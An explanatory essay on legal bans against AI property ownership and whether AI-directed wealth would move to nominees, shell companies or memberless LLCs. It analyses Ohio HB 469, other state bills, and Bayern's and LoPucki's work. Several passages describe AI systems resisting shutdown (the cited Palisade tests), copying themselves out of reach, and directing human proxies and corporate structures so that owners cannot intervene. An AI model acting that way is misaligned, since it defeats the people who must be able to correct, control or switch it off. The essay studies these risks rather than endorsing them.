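# Would barring AI systems from owning property stop them gaining wealth, or move it into human hands they control?

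## What it means to own, to control and to benefit, and where AI systems stand in law

An artificial intelligence (AI) system cannot currently own anything legally. It cannot hold a bank balance, a share or a house in its own name, and it cannot sue anyone who takes them. Several US states have passed or are considering bans to keep it that way, by denying AI systems legal personhood, property ownership, or both. But AI systems can place orders, move funds and send instructions to people, so they may come to direct wealth that legally belongs to somebody else. A ban might stop AI systems from building up wealth, or it might only shift the wealth into the names of people, companies and trusts that they direct. The outcome depends on how ownership works as well as on how capable the AI systems are.

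People worry about such wealth because money buys computing power, labour and influence, and because nobody yet knows how to ensure that an AI system pursues the goals its makers want. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* discusses the fear that AI systems would use contract rights to gain power and so become more dangerous. In *AI Risk and the Law of AGI* (2024), a shorter account of the same argument, they call this a serious concern, though less likely than it first seems. Other writers fear gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy and the state without any single seizure of power.

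### One flat and the three people behind it

Suppose the Land Registry, the official record of who owns land in England and Wales, lists Nadia as the owner of a rental flat. Petra paid for the flat, and Nadia signed a declaration that she holds it on Petra's behalf. Owen, a letting agent, chooses the tenants, orders repairs, and sets and collects the rent. Each month he passes the rent, less his fee, to Petra.

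Nadia has title, or legal ownership. Her name is on the record, and a court will protect her ownership. Owen has day-to-day control, which is the practical power to decide what happens to an asset, whoever has title. Petra has the benefit. This arrangement is not unusual or, on its face, improper.

Nadia is a nominee, someone who holds title for another party and acts on that party's instructions. HMRC's *TSEM9150*, a manual page from the UK tax authority, gives the usual wording as "A as nominee for B", under which A is the legal owner and B the beneficial owner. This is the simplest kind of trust. In a fuller trust, under the international definition that the *Recognition of Trusts Act 1987* brought into UK law, a person hands control of assets to a trustee, who must use them for someone else's benefit or a stated purpose. The assets form a separate fund and are not part of the trustee's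 own estate. Unlike Nadia, who does as Petra asks, a trustee may therefore have wide powers of decision as well as title, while keeping none of the income.

Under UK income tax law, the person "receiving or entitled to the profits" owes the tax on rent, and HMRC's *PIM1030* explains that this test does not rely on the concepts of land law. Here that person is Petra, because Owen collects the rent as an agent and Nadia is only a name on the documents. HMRC cites a tribunal case, *Bobat*, in which a father owed the tax on rent from property that his children legally owned, because he was its beneficial owner. Lawmakers can thus write a rule that disregards legal title, as tax law has long done.

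Petra could also put the flat in a company's name instead of Nadia's. A company is a legal person, meaning anything the law lets own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Human beings are legal persons too (lawyers call them natural persons), and as Salib and Goldstein point out, the law already gives these powers to non-human bodies such as corporations and nation-states. If Petra's company does nothing except hold the flat, most people would call it a shell company, a term used loosely for any company with little or no business of its own, even one that holds something valuable. FATF, which sets international anti-money-laundering standards, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units, define the term more strictly in their joint study *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), as an incorporated company with no independent operations, significant assets,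 ongoing business activities or employees. Petra could still use Nadia as the company's nominee director or shareholder, which is lawful in most countries.

With companies, "beneficial owner" has a second meaning. In property law, it is the party for whom somebody else holds title. Under anti-money-laundering rules, it is the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company or trust, through a controlling stake or other means. Petra fits both descriptions, since the company is hers in substance and she can dismiss Owen at any time. The two meanings refer to different people when one person gives the orders and another gets the money. The anti-money-laundering meaning matters more for AI systems because it covers control and rests on the assumption that a human being is at the end of the chain of ownership or control.

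### The default rule for AI systems

An AI system could take over Owen's work, advertising the flat, screening applicants, adjusting the rent and booking the plumber. It would not be an agent in law, as Owen was, because an agent must be a person. Under the default American rule, as Salib and Goldstein state it, AI systems today are the property of the companies that create them and have no legal rights or duties. Most customers don't own the system they use but pay for it as a service. If Petra subscribes to one and sets it to manage the flat, she is its operator, meaning the person or firm that runs an AI system and answers for it in law. The rent belongs to her, and the developer gets a subscription fee. Likewise, the profits from a program that trades shares belong to whoever owns the trading account.

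The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, came close to stating this rule outright in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025). Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register the copyright in a picture, listing his software, the "Creativity Machine", as sole author and himself as owner. The judges held that the Copyright Act requires a human author, partly because copyright vests in the author the moment a work exists, so an entity that cannot own property cannot be an author under that statute. "Machines do not have property," they wrote, and they noted that the Act's mentions of computer programs presuppose that the programs have an owner. The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026).

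The case also limits the rule, because although the money an AI system earns belongs to some person or company, some of what it makes may belong to nobody. Thaler argued that the copyright should pass to him as an employee's work passes to an employer. The trial court answered that the image had never been eligible for copyright, so there was nothing to pass on. Thaler also argued that he was the author himself because he had built and used the machine, but the appeal judges did not decide that point because he had raised it too late.

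The judgment includes the example of married women in the nineteenth century, who wrote books that qualified for copyright although the law of the time forbade them to own the copyrights. The example is relevant to ownership bans more generally, because the law determined who owned the valuable property these women produced but did not stop them from producing it.

English law reaches the same conclusion when dealing with liability. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on harms from AI on 7 July 2026. Its position is that AI has no legal personality and cannot owe duties or incur liability, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms*. Nobody can therefore be vicariously liable for an AI system, as an employer is for an employee's wrongs, because the law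 does not recognise the system as a wrongdoer. An employer may still be liable for an employee who uses AI badly. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified* adds that businesses cannot escape responsibility by pointing out that a chatbot produced the falsehood, while developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harms they could not foresee. Most of the liability therefore falls on the operator, which works well as long as there is an operator who has some idea of what the system is doing.

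### What "an AI accumulates wealth" can mean

The phrase covers very different situations. In the most ordinary one, the AI system earns money for an owner, who makes the decisions. It fills Petra's flat faster than Owen did, so her income goes up. She reads the monthly figures, overrules the system when she dislikes its choice of tenant, and spends the rent as she pleases. If a million landlords did the same, AI systems would earn enormous sums for them without gaining any power.

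Suppose instead that Petra stops reading the figures. The system sets the rent aside, picks a second flat, instructs a solicitor and arranges for the company to buy it. Nadia, as director, signs whatever arrives in her inbox. The company has title to both flats, and Petra could have the money if she asked for it, but in practice the system decides what the assets are for. Nadia and the company have become its proxies. A proxy, such as a nominee, is any person, company or trust through which an AI system directs assets it does not own.

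The Tax Justice Network, which campaigns on tax and financial secrecy, makes a similar distinction in an essay on companies run by AI. A person who writes a program to buy gold below one price and sell it above another still controls what happens, because the program carries out instructions. A founder with no technical background might instead pay for an AI service and leave every decision to a system whose developers cannot always predict or explain it. That founder has no actual influence over the company and could not reasonably count as its beneficial owner on grounds of control. In another example from the essay, someone asks an open-source model to make money and the model sets up companies of its own accord, in which case that person might own no part of them.

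The founder example draws its conclusion a little too quickly. Petra could not predict which tenants Owen would choose either, but she still controlled the flat because she could sack him. Likewise, an operator still controls an AI system that surprises them every day if they can stop it and take the money back, and would notice when they had reason to. The operator loses control when they cannot intervene, or when they have gone so long without intervening that nobody would know when to do it. Control is a matter of degree, and in many real cases an honest observer will not be able to say who is deciding.

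The remaining possibility is that the AI system holds title itself. The Land Registry would list the system as owner, and a court would act against a trespasser on the system's behalf. The default rule does not allow this. Even if the system could hold title, it would not necessarily control the property, just as a child who owns money does not decide how her guardian invests it.

A law that denies property rights to AI systems directly applies to only one of these situations, the one where the AI system holds title, because the law governs who may be recorded as an owner. When Nadia's company buys the second flat, every name on the documents belongs to someone the law allows to own property, so no one has broken the ban and a court has no forbidden owner to remove. Where Petra makes the decisions herself, there is nothing for a ban to prevent, and it is hard to see why its supporters would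 object.

The indirect effects could still be large. An AI system without title cannot go to court if Nadia sells both flats and disappears with the proceeds. It depends on her honesty, her hope of further fees, or the chance that Petra will sue. This dependence exists even without a ban, because the default rule already denies AI systems title. A ban would go further and close off the alternative of a registered route, meaning any legal form that would let people hold AI-run assets openly under a recorded name. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib have proposed one version, the A-corp, a company with identified human owners and AI management.

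### Two quantities to compare

Answering this question with evidence requires measuring two quantities. The first is the amount, which is the total value of the assets whose use AI systems decide, whether or not the systems hold title to them. This total excludes money that an AI system earns for an attentive owner. The second is visibility, which is the share of the total that the authorities can trace to an AI system's control.

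Visibility in this sense requires more than a public record of the asset. FATF and the Egmont Group warn that "visibility does not equate to transparency", since schemes to conceal ownership often operate openly through companies that look legitimate. Even an accurate register may not show who benefits from an asset. HMRC's *TSEM9921* describes a woman who claimed that half the rent from a flat was her husband's for tax purposes, because she had put the property into joint names. The Land Registry record listed only her, which disproved the claim about joint names, but HMRC still had to check for other evidence that her husband had a share. There was none, and neither check would have revealed it if software had been choosing the tenants.

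The total wealth that AI systems direct and the part of it hidden from the authorities can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, AI systems direct £100 million under a ban, and the authorities can trace a tenth of it, so £90 million is hidden. Under a registered route the total grows to £300 million, because holding assets is safer and cheaper, but the authorities can trace 80 per cent, so only £60 million is hidden. Somebody who worries about the total will prefer the ban, while somebody who worries about what governments cannot see will prefer the route. If the authorities could trace only 60 per cent under the route, £120 million would be hidden, and the route would be worse on both counts. On these figures, less is hidden under the route than under the ban only if the authorities can trace more than 70 per cent.

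How much wealth AI systems would control under a ban depends heavily on what human proxies cost, how often they cheat, and whether AI systems can manage money and people well enough to make a proxy worth having. How visible that wealth would be depends on what ownership registers and banks can detect. If AI systems could register to own property, the key figure would be how many of those able to hide chose to register, which depends on what registration gives them and how much tax comes with it.

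## The case for a ban

The state legislators who want to bar AI systems from owning property talk mostly about blame and hardly about wealth. Thaddeus Claggett, the Republican behind Ohio's House Bill 469, wants courts to be able to find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind", as Evans (2025) reported in *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood*. Cody Maynard, who has a similar bill in Oklahoma, thinks AI should not have "any more rights than a hammer would", according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*. In Missouri, Senator Mike Moon wants a framework that avoids harm but lets the technology expand, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations*. Property matters to the argument about blame because a person who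 wins a lawsuit has to collect the money from someone.

### Someone to sue, and money to collect

Suppose the law let AI systems own property and answer for their own debts, and a haulage company put one in charge of its lorries. A lorry hits a cyclist, who wins £2 million in damages. The judgment is against the AI system alone, because it was driving and is a separate legal person from the company. The system has paid nearly all its earnings to the company each month as fees, so it has only £40,000 in the bank and the cyclist recovers 2 per cent of her damages.

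Companies can already try to avoid debts by using a subsidiary that has too little money to pay them. Courts sometimes respond by making the parent company pay, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. A subsidiary at least has human directors, whom a court can question, disqualify or, in serious cases, jail. In Daily Maverick's *The vexed spectre of awarding legal personhood to AI* (2026), the historian Yuval Noah Harari objects to AI-run companies partly because prison means nothing to a machine.

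Under a ban, the lorry, the bank account and the profits all belong to the company, so the cyclist can claim against all of them. Supporters have cases like this in mind. Maynard's example is a firm that blames its self-driving software for a crash. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the Ohio bill for closing a loophole that would let a corporation deploy an AI system and then deny responsibility for the damage. Pope Leo XIV has warned that personhood for AI could leave injured people facing a "faceless entity", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI bots become conscious?* (2026).

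The loophole does not exist today, because under the default rule a company that blamed its software would be blaming its own property. A ban would therefore be a precaution that changes little at first. It would prevent courts from gradually recognising AI systems case by case, and a later legislature that wanted to recognise them would have to repeal the ban openly. It is also much easier to refuse the right early than to take it back once investors have money in AI-owned businesses and will fight to keep them.

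### Keeping the power to switch it off

In *A warning about 'model welfare'*, Mustafa Suleyman (2026), the head of Microsoft AI, argues that granting AI systems rights and personhood would make them much harder to align and contain, and that people might find it impossible to control a system that believed it had rights. The state sponsors mostly leave out this argument about power. Suleyman mainly criticizes Anthropic, a rival developer that trains its Claude models on a document that treats their moral status as an open question. In Mint's *Humanity's choices on AI today will shape the future*, he adds that a system that believed it had rights would, given enough agency, compete with people for computing power and demand more autonomy.

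His argument also applies to bank accounts, though he is not writing about them. If Petra stops trusting the system that manages her flats, she can cancel the subscription and move the rent elsewhere without asking anyone, because the money is hers. If the system held title, she would need a court order, and in the meantime it could spend the money on lawyers, or on computing power to run a copy of itself somewhere she could not reach. When the system has no title, whoever can switch it off can also take back everything it has been using. For someone worried about how much wealth AI systems direct, this is a better argument for a ban than the one about lorries.

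Suleyman cites tests by Palisade Research in which some models subverted a shutdown mechanism up to 97 per cent of the time, even when explicitly told not to. Those models owned no property, so the tests are a reason to worry about shutdown whether or not the law lets AI systems own things. They support a ban only if owning assets would make resistance more effective, which is plausible, but Palisade didn't test it. Suleyman's position also suits his employer, since Microsoft competes with Anthropic and is one of its biggest customers.

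Much of his case depends on AI systems not being conscious, and he has said he would change his mind if new evidence emerged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026). The case for a property ban does not depend on that premise. The law lets companies own property even though they have no feelings, and the cyclist would still need someone to pay her if an AI system turned out to be conscious.

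### Ohio House Bill 469, clause by clause

The first section of the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* defines AI as any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, including by "rules-based logic". Cory Scott, who heads a cybersecurity centre at Cleveland State University, pointed out that this would cover spellcheck and GPS navigation. Claggett has promised to narrow the definition.

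Sections 1357.02 to 1357.04 of the bill declare all AI systems nonsentient and bar them from being persons under Ohio law. An AI system also cannot be a spouse, which would keep it from making the financial and medical decisions that spouses can make for each other. Nor can it serve as an officer, director or manager of a company, and any attempt to appoint an AI system to these roles is void.

Under section 1357.05, the property clause, Ohio would not recognise AI systems as entities capable of "owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property", including land, intellectual property, financial accounts and digital assets. The state would instead attribute any assets "generated, managed, or otherwise associated with an AI system" to the person responsible for the system's "development, deployment, or operation".

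The "or" in that last phrase could cause trouble. Suppose a software firm built the system that runs Petra's flats, a letting agency supplies it to landlords, and Petra operates it. All three fit the description, and the bill doesn't rank them. The word "managed" could also cause trouble. A pension company that invests its customers' savings with a trading program is responsible for operating it, so a literal reading would give the company the savings. The Consumer Choice Center's *Married to the Wrong Idea* raises a related worry about trading bots and smart contracts, which are programs that carry out a transaction automatically. Judges would probably avoid such results, because the clause is evidently meant to stop assets from ending up with no owner, but clearer drafting would save them from having to.

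The clause also does not guarantee a human owner. The bill's definition of a person includes any entity with legal personhood, so a company can be the person responsible for an AI system. People usually own or control companies, although some legal scholars argue that American law already permits companies with no members.

Under the liability rules, an AI system cannot be liable for anything. Section 1357.06 makes the owner or user who directed the system responsible for any harm, whether or not they used it as intended. "Owner" covers anyone who creates, deploys, operates or controls the system. Developers and manufacturers may also be liable for defects in design, construction or instructions, but they are liable for a customer's misuse only if someone proves negligence or a design defect. Owners must keep proper oversight of any system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety.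 An owner who fails to do so may be negligent, and calling the system "aligned" does not excuse them.

An owner might be a subsidiary with no money, so section 1357.11 covers the companies behind it. In *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, Strohacker (2025), an attorney at the legislature's research service, lists three grounds for making them pay:

- someone deliberately left the subsidiary short of money to avoid paying damages;
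- someone used the corporate structure to hide or deflect liability;
- the parent directly controlled the AI system, or decisions about its risks, while sheltering behind layers of companies.

The claimant has to prove one of these. The cyclist would have a decent case against a haulage company that had set up its business this way, but much of her evidence would be in the company's own files.

TechNet, a trade group whose members include several leading AI firms, opposes the bill. It argues that product liability law already covers faulty design and that the new rules pose "an existential risk" for developers. But Scott says product liability generally does not cover software, because software is not tangible property. If he is right, the bill's reference to "principles of product liability" may help injured people less than it appears to.

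A state can also pursue accountability without legislating on personhood or property. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607, introduced in October 2026 and still in committee in mid-November, would classify chatbots as consumer products. Providers could then be liable for injuries to users even if they had taken all reasonable care, as Giella (2026) explains in *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*. This would give a user harmed by a chatbot a stronger claim than Ohio offers. The Institute for Law & AI has proposed giving AI agents legal duties but no rights, so that courts could judge whether their actions were legal. That proposal is compatible with a ban on owning property, but it is hard to reconcile with Ohio's rule that an AI system cannot bear liability.

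A legislator who only wants a defendant who can pay could therefore vote for the New Jersey bill without barring AI systems from owning property. The accountability argument shows that AI personhood would be dangerous if it let companies offload their debts, but not that a ban is the only protection.

### The other states

Some of these measures deal with property expressly, and others only with personhood.

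| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Personhood | Property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, law of 2022 | In force | Denied | Not addressed |
| North Dakota, law of 2023 | In force | Denied | Not addressed |
| Utah, law of 2024 | In force | Denied | Not addressed |
| Ohio, HB 469 | In House committee; last known hearing November 2025 | Denied | Denied |
| Missouri, HB 1769 | No floor vote known | Denied | Denied |
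| Missouri, Moon's Senate bill | Committee hearing in March 2026; no floor vote known | Denied | Denied |
| Oklahoma, HB 3546 | Passed the House, stopped in the Senate | Denied | Not addressed |
| Kentucky, Camuel's proposal | Announced for 2027 | Denied | Not in the announcement |

Idaho, North Dakota and Utah chose the shorter kind of ban. Their laws deny personhood to AI, along with animals and inanimate objects, and Oklahoma's bill follows the same pattern. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, the Oklahoma bill would not affect any company that the law already recognised as a person before 1 November 2026, so an existing company would keep its personhood even if an AI system ran it.

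Maynard's stated aim was to stop anyone using AI "to claim legal standing or avoid accountability", according to the Oklahoma House of Representatives' *Maynard AI Safeguards Pass First Committee* (2026). HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that his bill passed the House but stalled in the Senate, and that he may introduce a new version.

Leaving out property makes less difference than the table suggests, because only a legal person can own anything. A law that denies AI systems personhood therefore denies them ownership too. Ohio and Missouri also specify who gets the assets and bar AI systems from management posts. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* follows Ohio closely and assigns assets to a human or a "legally recognized organization". It is slightly more favorable to claimants because it lets courts hold parent companies accountable,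 whereas Ohio's version exempts them, with listed exceptions. The Missouri Chamber of Commerce complained that the definitions in Moon's version were unclear and would invite litigation.

Ohio's bill belongs to the 2025–2026 session and will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the end of the year. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists three hearings, the last on 13 November 2025, and no vote. Fox News noted that Claggett chairs the committee considering the bill, so a hostile chairman is not the obstacle.

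Kentucky's proposal comes from a Democrat, Adrielle Camuel, so the idea is not confined to one party. Her concern is criminal liability, as James (2026) reported in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*. She wants to ensure that nobody escapes it by using AI to carry out a crime, according to Buczek (2026) in *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*.

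### What happens to a human who obeys

If Petra's flats were in Ohio and HB 469 were law, Petra would still ignore the figures, Nadia would still sign whatever arrived, and the company would buy a third flat that the system had picked. As before, it would be hard to find anyone who had broken the law.

Under section 1357.05, a court could not recognise the AI system as capable of controlling the flats, so any claim that the system had a right to decide what happens to them would fail. But nobody needs to make that claim while Nadia keeps signing. The section leaves her free to follow the system's instructions, and the bill contains no offence or fine for doing so.

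Refusing to recognise that an AI system controls property could make that property harder to recover. If a system has the only password to a cryptocurrency wallet, it controls the coins in practice, and a court trying to recover them would do better to start from that fact. The problem is worse if the system's creator is dead or anonymous and nobody is operating it. The attribution rule then cannot make anyone responsible, and because any attempt to hold the system itself liable is void, an injured person has no one to sue.

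Two other sections come closer to covering Petra's arrangement. One says an AI system may not "serve as" a manager, and a judge might decide that this one was in effect managing the company. But the only stated consequence is that the system's appointment is void, which has no effect here because nobody appointed it. The other section, the duty of oversight, fits better because Petra has stopped overseeing anything. That might be negligence, but a negligence claim normally requires that someone suffered harm. The flats are making money and the tenants are content, so nobody has a reason to sue.

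It is also unclear who would notice hidden AI control. Section 1357.12 requires owners and developers to notify the authorities when an AI system is involved in a death, a serious injury or major property damage, but a system that only bought flats would not trigger that duty. The bill creates no register, inspector or enforcement body. In *H.B. 469 Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, Meeker (2025), a budget analyst for the legislature, concluded that the bill would have no direct fiscal effect on the state or its local governments, which suggests that neither would be looking for such control. Detection would depend on an injured person's lawyer, a suspicious bank, or a falling-out between Petra and Nadia.

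A legislature could go further than the Ohio bill or Missouri's HB 1769 and make it an offence to hold assets on an AI system's instructions without any human review. Prosecutors would then have to distinguish Nadia from a pensioner who buys whatever fund an app recommends, and both could say they had thought about it and agreed.

### Why a leaky ban might still help

The best reply is that a ban does not have to prevent every evasion, because an AI system that evaded it could not enforce its claims in court. Laws that deny enforcement can discourage an activity without punishing anyone. From 1845 until 2007, English courts would not enforce a bet, so a gambler whose bookmaker refused to pay could not sue.

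An AI system under a ban is in much the same position, with no enforceable claim on a nominee who keeps the money. It also cannot borrow in its own name, because few lenders will lend to anyone they cannot sue. The disadvantage should be greatest for assets such as land, which are valuable, slow to sell and registered in someone else's name, and smallest for digital assets that anyone with the password can move in seconds.

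The history of betting also shows the limits of the argument. A large, legal bookmaking industry grew up in Britain while its contracts were unenforceable, and bookmakers paid winning bets mainly because they wanted their customers to come back. An AI system might similarly manage without courts if it paid its nominees well every month, but only for as long as they kept to the arrangement.

Most of this disadvantage comes from the default rule and would exist without a ban. A ban would make it as permanent as a statute can and close any registered route to ownership. Closing that route keeps down the wealth that AI systems direct if proxies are expensive and unreliable. But if AI systems can hire loyal proxies cheaply, that wealth will grow anyway under other people's names, and the state will have given up a chance to track it.

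## The case that control finds a way round a ban

Petra can still take back control of her flats, however long she has ignored the figures, because she owns the company that holds them and could dismiss the AI system tomorrow. Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, has argued since 2014 that American law also allows a company with no human owner. If he is right, software could direct such a company's assets with no owner to overrule it, and a ban on AI ownership might not apply because the company would own the assets.

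### A company with no members

Bayern's argument is about the limited liability company (LLC), an American business form. An LLC's owners, called members, set its rules in a private contract, the operating agreement, and state laws let them agree to almost anything. Delaware's stated policy is to give "maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract".

Contracts often make a duty depend on a fact that nobody knows at signing. A baker can agree to pay whatever wheat costs on Friday. Similarly, an operating agreement can commit a company to buying whichever flat a program selects. The program is not a party to the agreement and has no rights, but anyone can check what it selected, and the agreement binds the company to that selection. Bayern's *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems* (2017) makes the general point that an enforceable agreement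 can give legal effect to any state of an algorithm that people can observe.

Letting a program direct an LLC changes little while the LLC has members who can amend its operating agreement. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, describes how the members could drop out. A founder sets up an LLC as its only member and adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as a program determines. The founder transfers the program, and any machine it runs on, to the company, and then gives up membership. The company now owns the program that directs it, and no human can change the company's rules from inside.

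Suppose Petra did this with the company that holds her flats. The company would still have title, and the AI system would have control. Nobody would have a right to the rent unless the agreement granted it. If a bank asked for the company's beneficial owner, there would be no such person to name.

Bayern has in mind a limited kind of legal personhood that leaves constitutional rights aside. The company would still have to obey the law, and a state could regulate it, sue it or dissolve it. The program need not be sophisticated, and one of his examples is an online broker of cloud storage. But a program with no way to hire a lawyer could lose lawsuits by default.

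Such a company could also take a job that an AI system cannot hold itself, such as formally replacing Owen as Petra's letting agent. Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, calls this indirect route "the alchemy of algorithmic entities".

### Whether a court would allow it

Most of the legal dispute is about whether an LLC survives its founder's departure. Matthew Scherer, a lawyer who writes about AI, argues that "an LLC ceases to be an LLC once it becomes memberless". In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), he relies heavily on definitions. New York's statute defines an LLC as an organisation of one or more persons, and other states divide LLCs into member-managed and manager-managed, which seems to assume that somebody is a member or manager. He also thinks courts would reject Bayern's reading as absurd, however well it fitted the wording of the statutes.

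Bayern has good answers on the definitions. New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and another section of the same statute allows an LLC with no members to continue in some cases. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute for the states, defines a member-managed LLC as any LLC that is not manager-managed, so those two categories cover every LLC. Virginia lets people form an LLC before it has any members and sets no default deadline for adding them. Technical.ly gives the more everyday example of a business whose partners have all died.

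But most of these companies lack an owner only temporarily. Lawyers form "shelf" companies so that a buyer can have one immediately, and when a member dies, somebody usually inherits. A legislature that accepts a temporary gap in ownership has not necessarily accepted a company designed never to have an owner.

Under the model act the gap normally lasts up to 90 days, after which the company dissolves. Bayern argues that this is a default rule, which the parties can change by agreement. The text seems to support him, because the 90-day limit is not on the act's list of dissolution rules that nobody can change. A judge who disliked the result could still hold that founders may lengthen the period but not abolish it. Even Lynn LoPucki, a law professor who fears such companies and so has reason to think them possible, calls Bayern's reading of the New York and uniform statutes "questionable"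 in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018).

Dissolution would not end the company at once. Scherer quoted a 1934 New York decision that equated a corporation's dissolution with its "utter extinction", but Bayern points out that the state's highest court reversed that decision the following year. A dissolved company can still sue, collect debts and sell assets while someone winds up its affairs. This can take years, and Bayern suggests that an algorithm could be in charge throughout.

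The winding-up period helps an AI system less than it might appear to, because the company must use it to pay creditors and hand out whatever is left. A system that kept buying flats would be doing the opposite of what the law required. Because the company has no members, it is also unclear who should receive the surplus. Fagan (2026) notes in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* that property law can reassign abandoned assets when nobody can trace the owner, but that AI systems able to copy themselves and trade independently complicate the established rules.

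To illustrate the absurdity, Bayern imagines that a robot-run LLC buys a house for $350,000 and that the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. They sue, but nobody has wronged them, and he sees no sensible remedy, since the seller could hardly take back the house and keep the money. But a judge could let the sale stand, declare the company dissolved and appoint someone to sell the house.

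Bayern's other question, about who would have the right to sue, is harder for his critics to answer, but legislators could settle it. For example, a bill in the Nevada Legislature authorises the Secretary of State, or anyone harmed by an LLC's failure to dissolve, to ask a court to dissolve the company.

He also observes that lawyers once regarded the one-person company, now common, as a loophole. That history shows that company law can come to accept unusual structures, but one-person companies had owners who wanted them and could lobby for them. A company with no members might well survive in a state with a permissive statute, but keeping valuable assets in one would be risky until a court has ruled on such a company.

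### Members who cannot interfere

Bayern's second design avoids the argument about members. The founder sets up two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and then withdraws from both. Each company still has a member, so both fit the definitions and the 90-day period never starts.

In Delaware, a corporation's subsidiary cannot vote the shares it holds in its parent, because the parent's directors could otherwise use those votes to keep themselves in office. Bayern finds no such rule in the typical LLC statute. LoPucki, despite his doubts about companies with no members, accepts that two LLCs that own each other would work. A judge could still call the arrangement a sham, but would need a reason other than the absence of a member.

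An LLC can also have human members but leave them powerless under its operating agreement. Bayern imagines an LLC with 1,000 members scattered around the world. Any change needs the agreement of 990 members, and 20 have promised to vote no. A list of its owners would include only real people, but none of them could stop the program. He adds that four people who favoured the project could do much the same by requiring unanimity.

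He contrasts this with a founder who remains the only member and leaves the program alone. He says that arrangement is fragile because the founder could rewrite the agreement at any time and take the money. Petra is in that position now. The more elaborate designs matter because they would protect the assets an AI system directs from the humans who nominally own the company.

Ohio's House Bill 469 may not stop any of these designs. Its property clause assigns an AI system's assets to the person responsible for the system. In Bayern's first design, that could be the company itself, since it owns and operates the program, so the clause might only give the company what it already has. A court could instead choose the founder, who deployed the program, and that would at least put a human back in charge.

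The Ohio bill's bar on AI managers is a bigger obstacle. A judge could treat an operating agreement that defers to a program as an attempt to appoint the program as manager, which would be void. But this would mainly affect companies formed in Ohio. American courts normally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs, so Bayern needs only one state to accept his reading. Ohio could impose conditions on outside companies that do business there, but LoPucki notes that states seldom regulate such companies' internal affairs.

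### LoPucki's four claims

LoPucki uses the term "algorithmic entity" for a company, partnership or other legal entity in which an algorithm makes the decisions without human participation. He argues that four features of company law would keep governments from controlling such entities.

LoPucki first argues that most business forms are open to this kind of control. Bayern had thought that ordinary corporations were not, because they need a board of human directors. But Delaware lets a corporation's founding certificate provide otherwise, so LoPucki registered BA 230 Corporation with no board and an LLC as its manager. Delaware accepted the certificate, and later an annual tax report that named no director. In August 2017 the state's website still listed the corporation as in good standing.

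This is evidence of what a registry will file, but a court might disagree. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* favours allowing AI systems to be managers, but interprets current law as requiring corporate managers to be human.

LoPucki also examined company forms in eight places outside the United States: Britain, Germany, Switzerland, China, Japan, India, the Cayman Islands and a free-trade zone in the United Arab Emirates. All eight require a company to have at least one member or shareholder, but allow another company to fill that role. All but the Cayman Islands and the free-trade zone require a human in at least one post. Britain and Switzerland also forbid circular ownership. LoPucki cites *Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, which concluded that an autonomous system using a Swiss stock corporation could not do without human involvement.

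In most of these countries, an AI system would have to work through people. LoPucki still counts a company run this way as an algorithmic entity, as long as the people do what the algorithm tells them. He thinks such people would be easy to find, because there is already a trade in nominee directors, a few of whom have each held more than 4,000 directorships. British law calls someone whose instructions the directors habitually follow a "shadow director", but the term covers only persons. The AI system that instructs Nadia would therefore not be one, though its operator might be.

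He acknowledges that almost every country requires directors to act in what they believe are the company's best interests, whoever appointed them. This undercuts his claim that algorithms can "lawfully" have exclusive control of most company forms in most countries. Where the law requires a human director to use independent judgement, an algorithm can dictate every decision only if nobody enforces that rule.

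He next claims that companies can move. To avoid a new law, a company can sell its assets to a new company elsewhere, merge with one, or in many places just change its registration. Its operations can stay where they are. Six of the eight places let companies both enter and leave by at least one of these methods, while China and Japan allowed neither. Once registered somewhere, a company can do business almost anywhere. In the *Centros* case of 1999, the European Court of Justice held that Denmark must admit a company registered in Britain even though it did all its business in Denmark.

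LoPucki concludes that rules against algorithmic control cannot work until nearly every jurisdiction has adopted them. He imagines an entity that copies itself into ten jurisdictions, each with a 90 per cent chance of passing a ban, so it can expect to survive in one. But one is only the average, and if the ten legislatures decide independently, there is a 35 per cent chance that all of them pass the ban and no copy survives lawfully. The chance is higher if they imitate each other, as the similar bills in Ohio and Missouri suggest they do.

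Changing a company's registration also doesn't move its real estate, such as a flat in Ohio, and LoPucki accepts that a government can seize whatever remains within its borders. The argument about mobility is much stronger for cryptocurrency, software and money in foreign banks.

Detection is a problem for every kind of asset. Governments often do not know who controls the companies they register. According to LoPucki, the people named in Delaware's records might have no idea who was in charge, and in experiments, researchers have found it easy to obtain anonymous companies from firms that set them up. LoPucki thought a federal bill to collect the names of beneficial owners was unlikely to pass. Congress passed such a law in 2021, but the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States in March 2025, so much of his complaint still applies.

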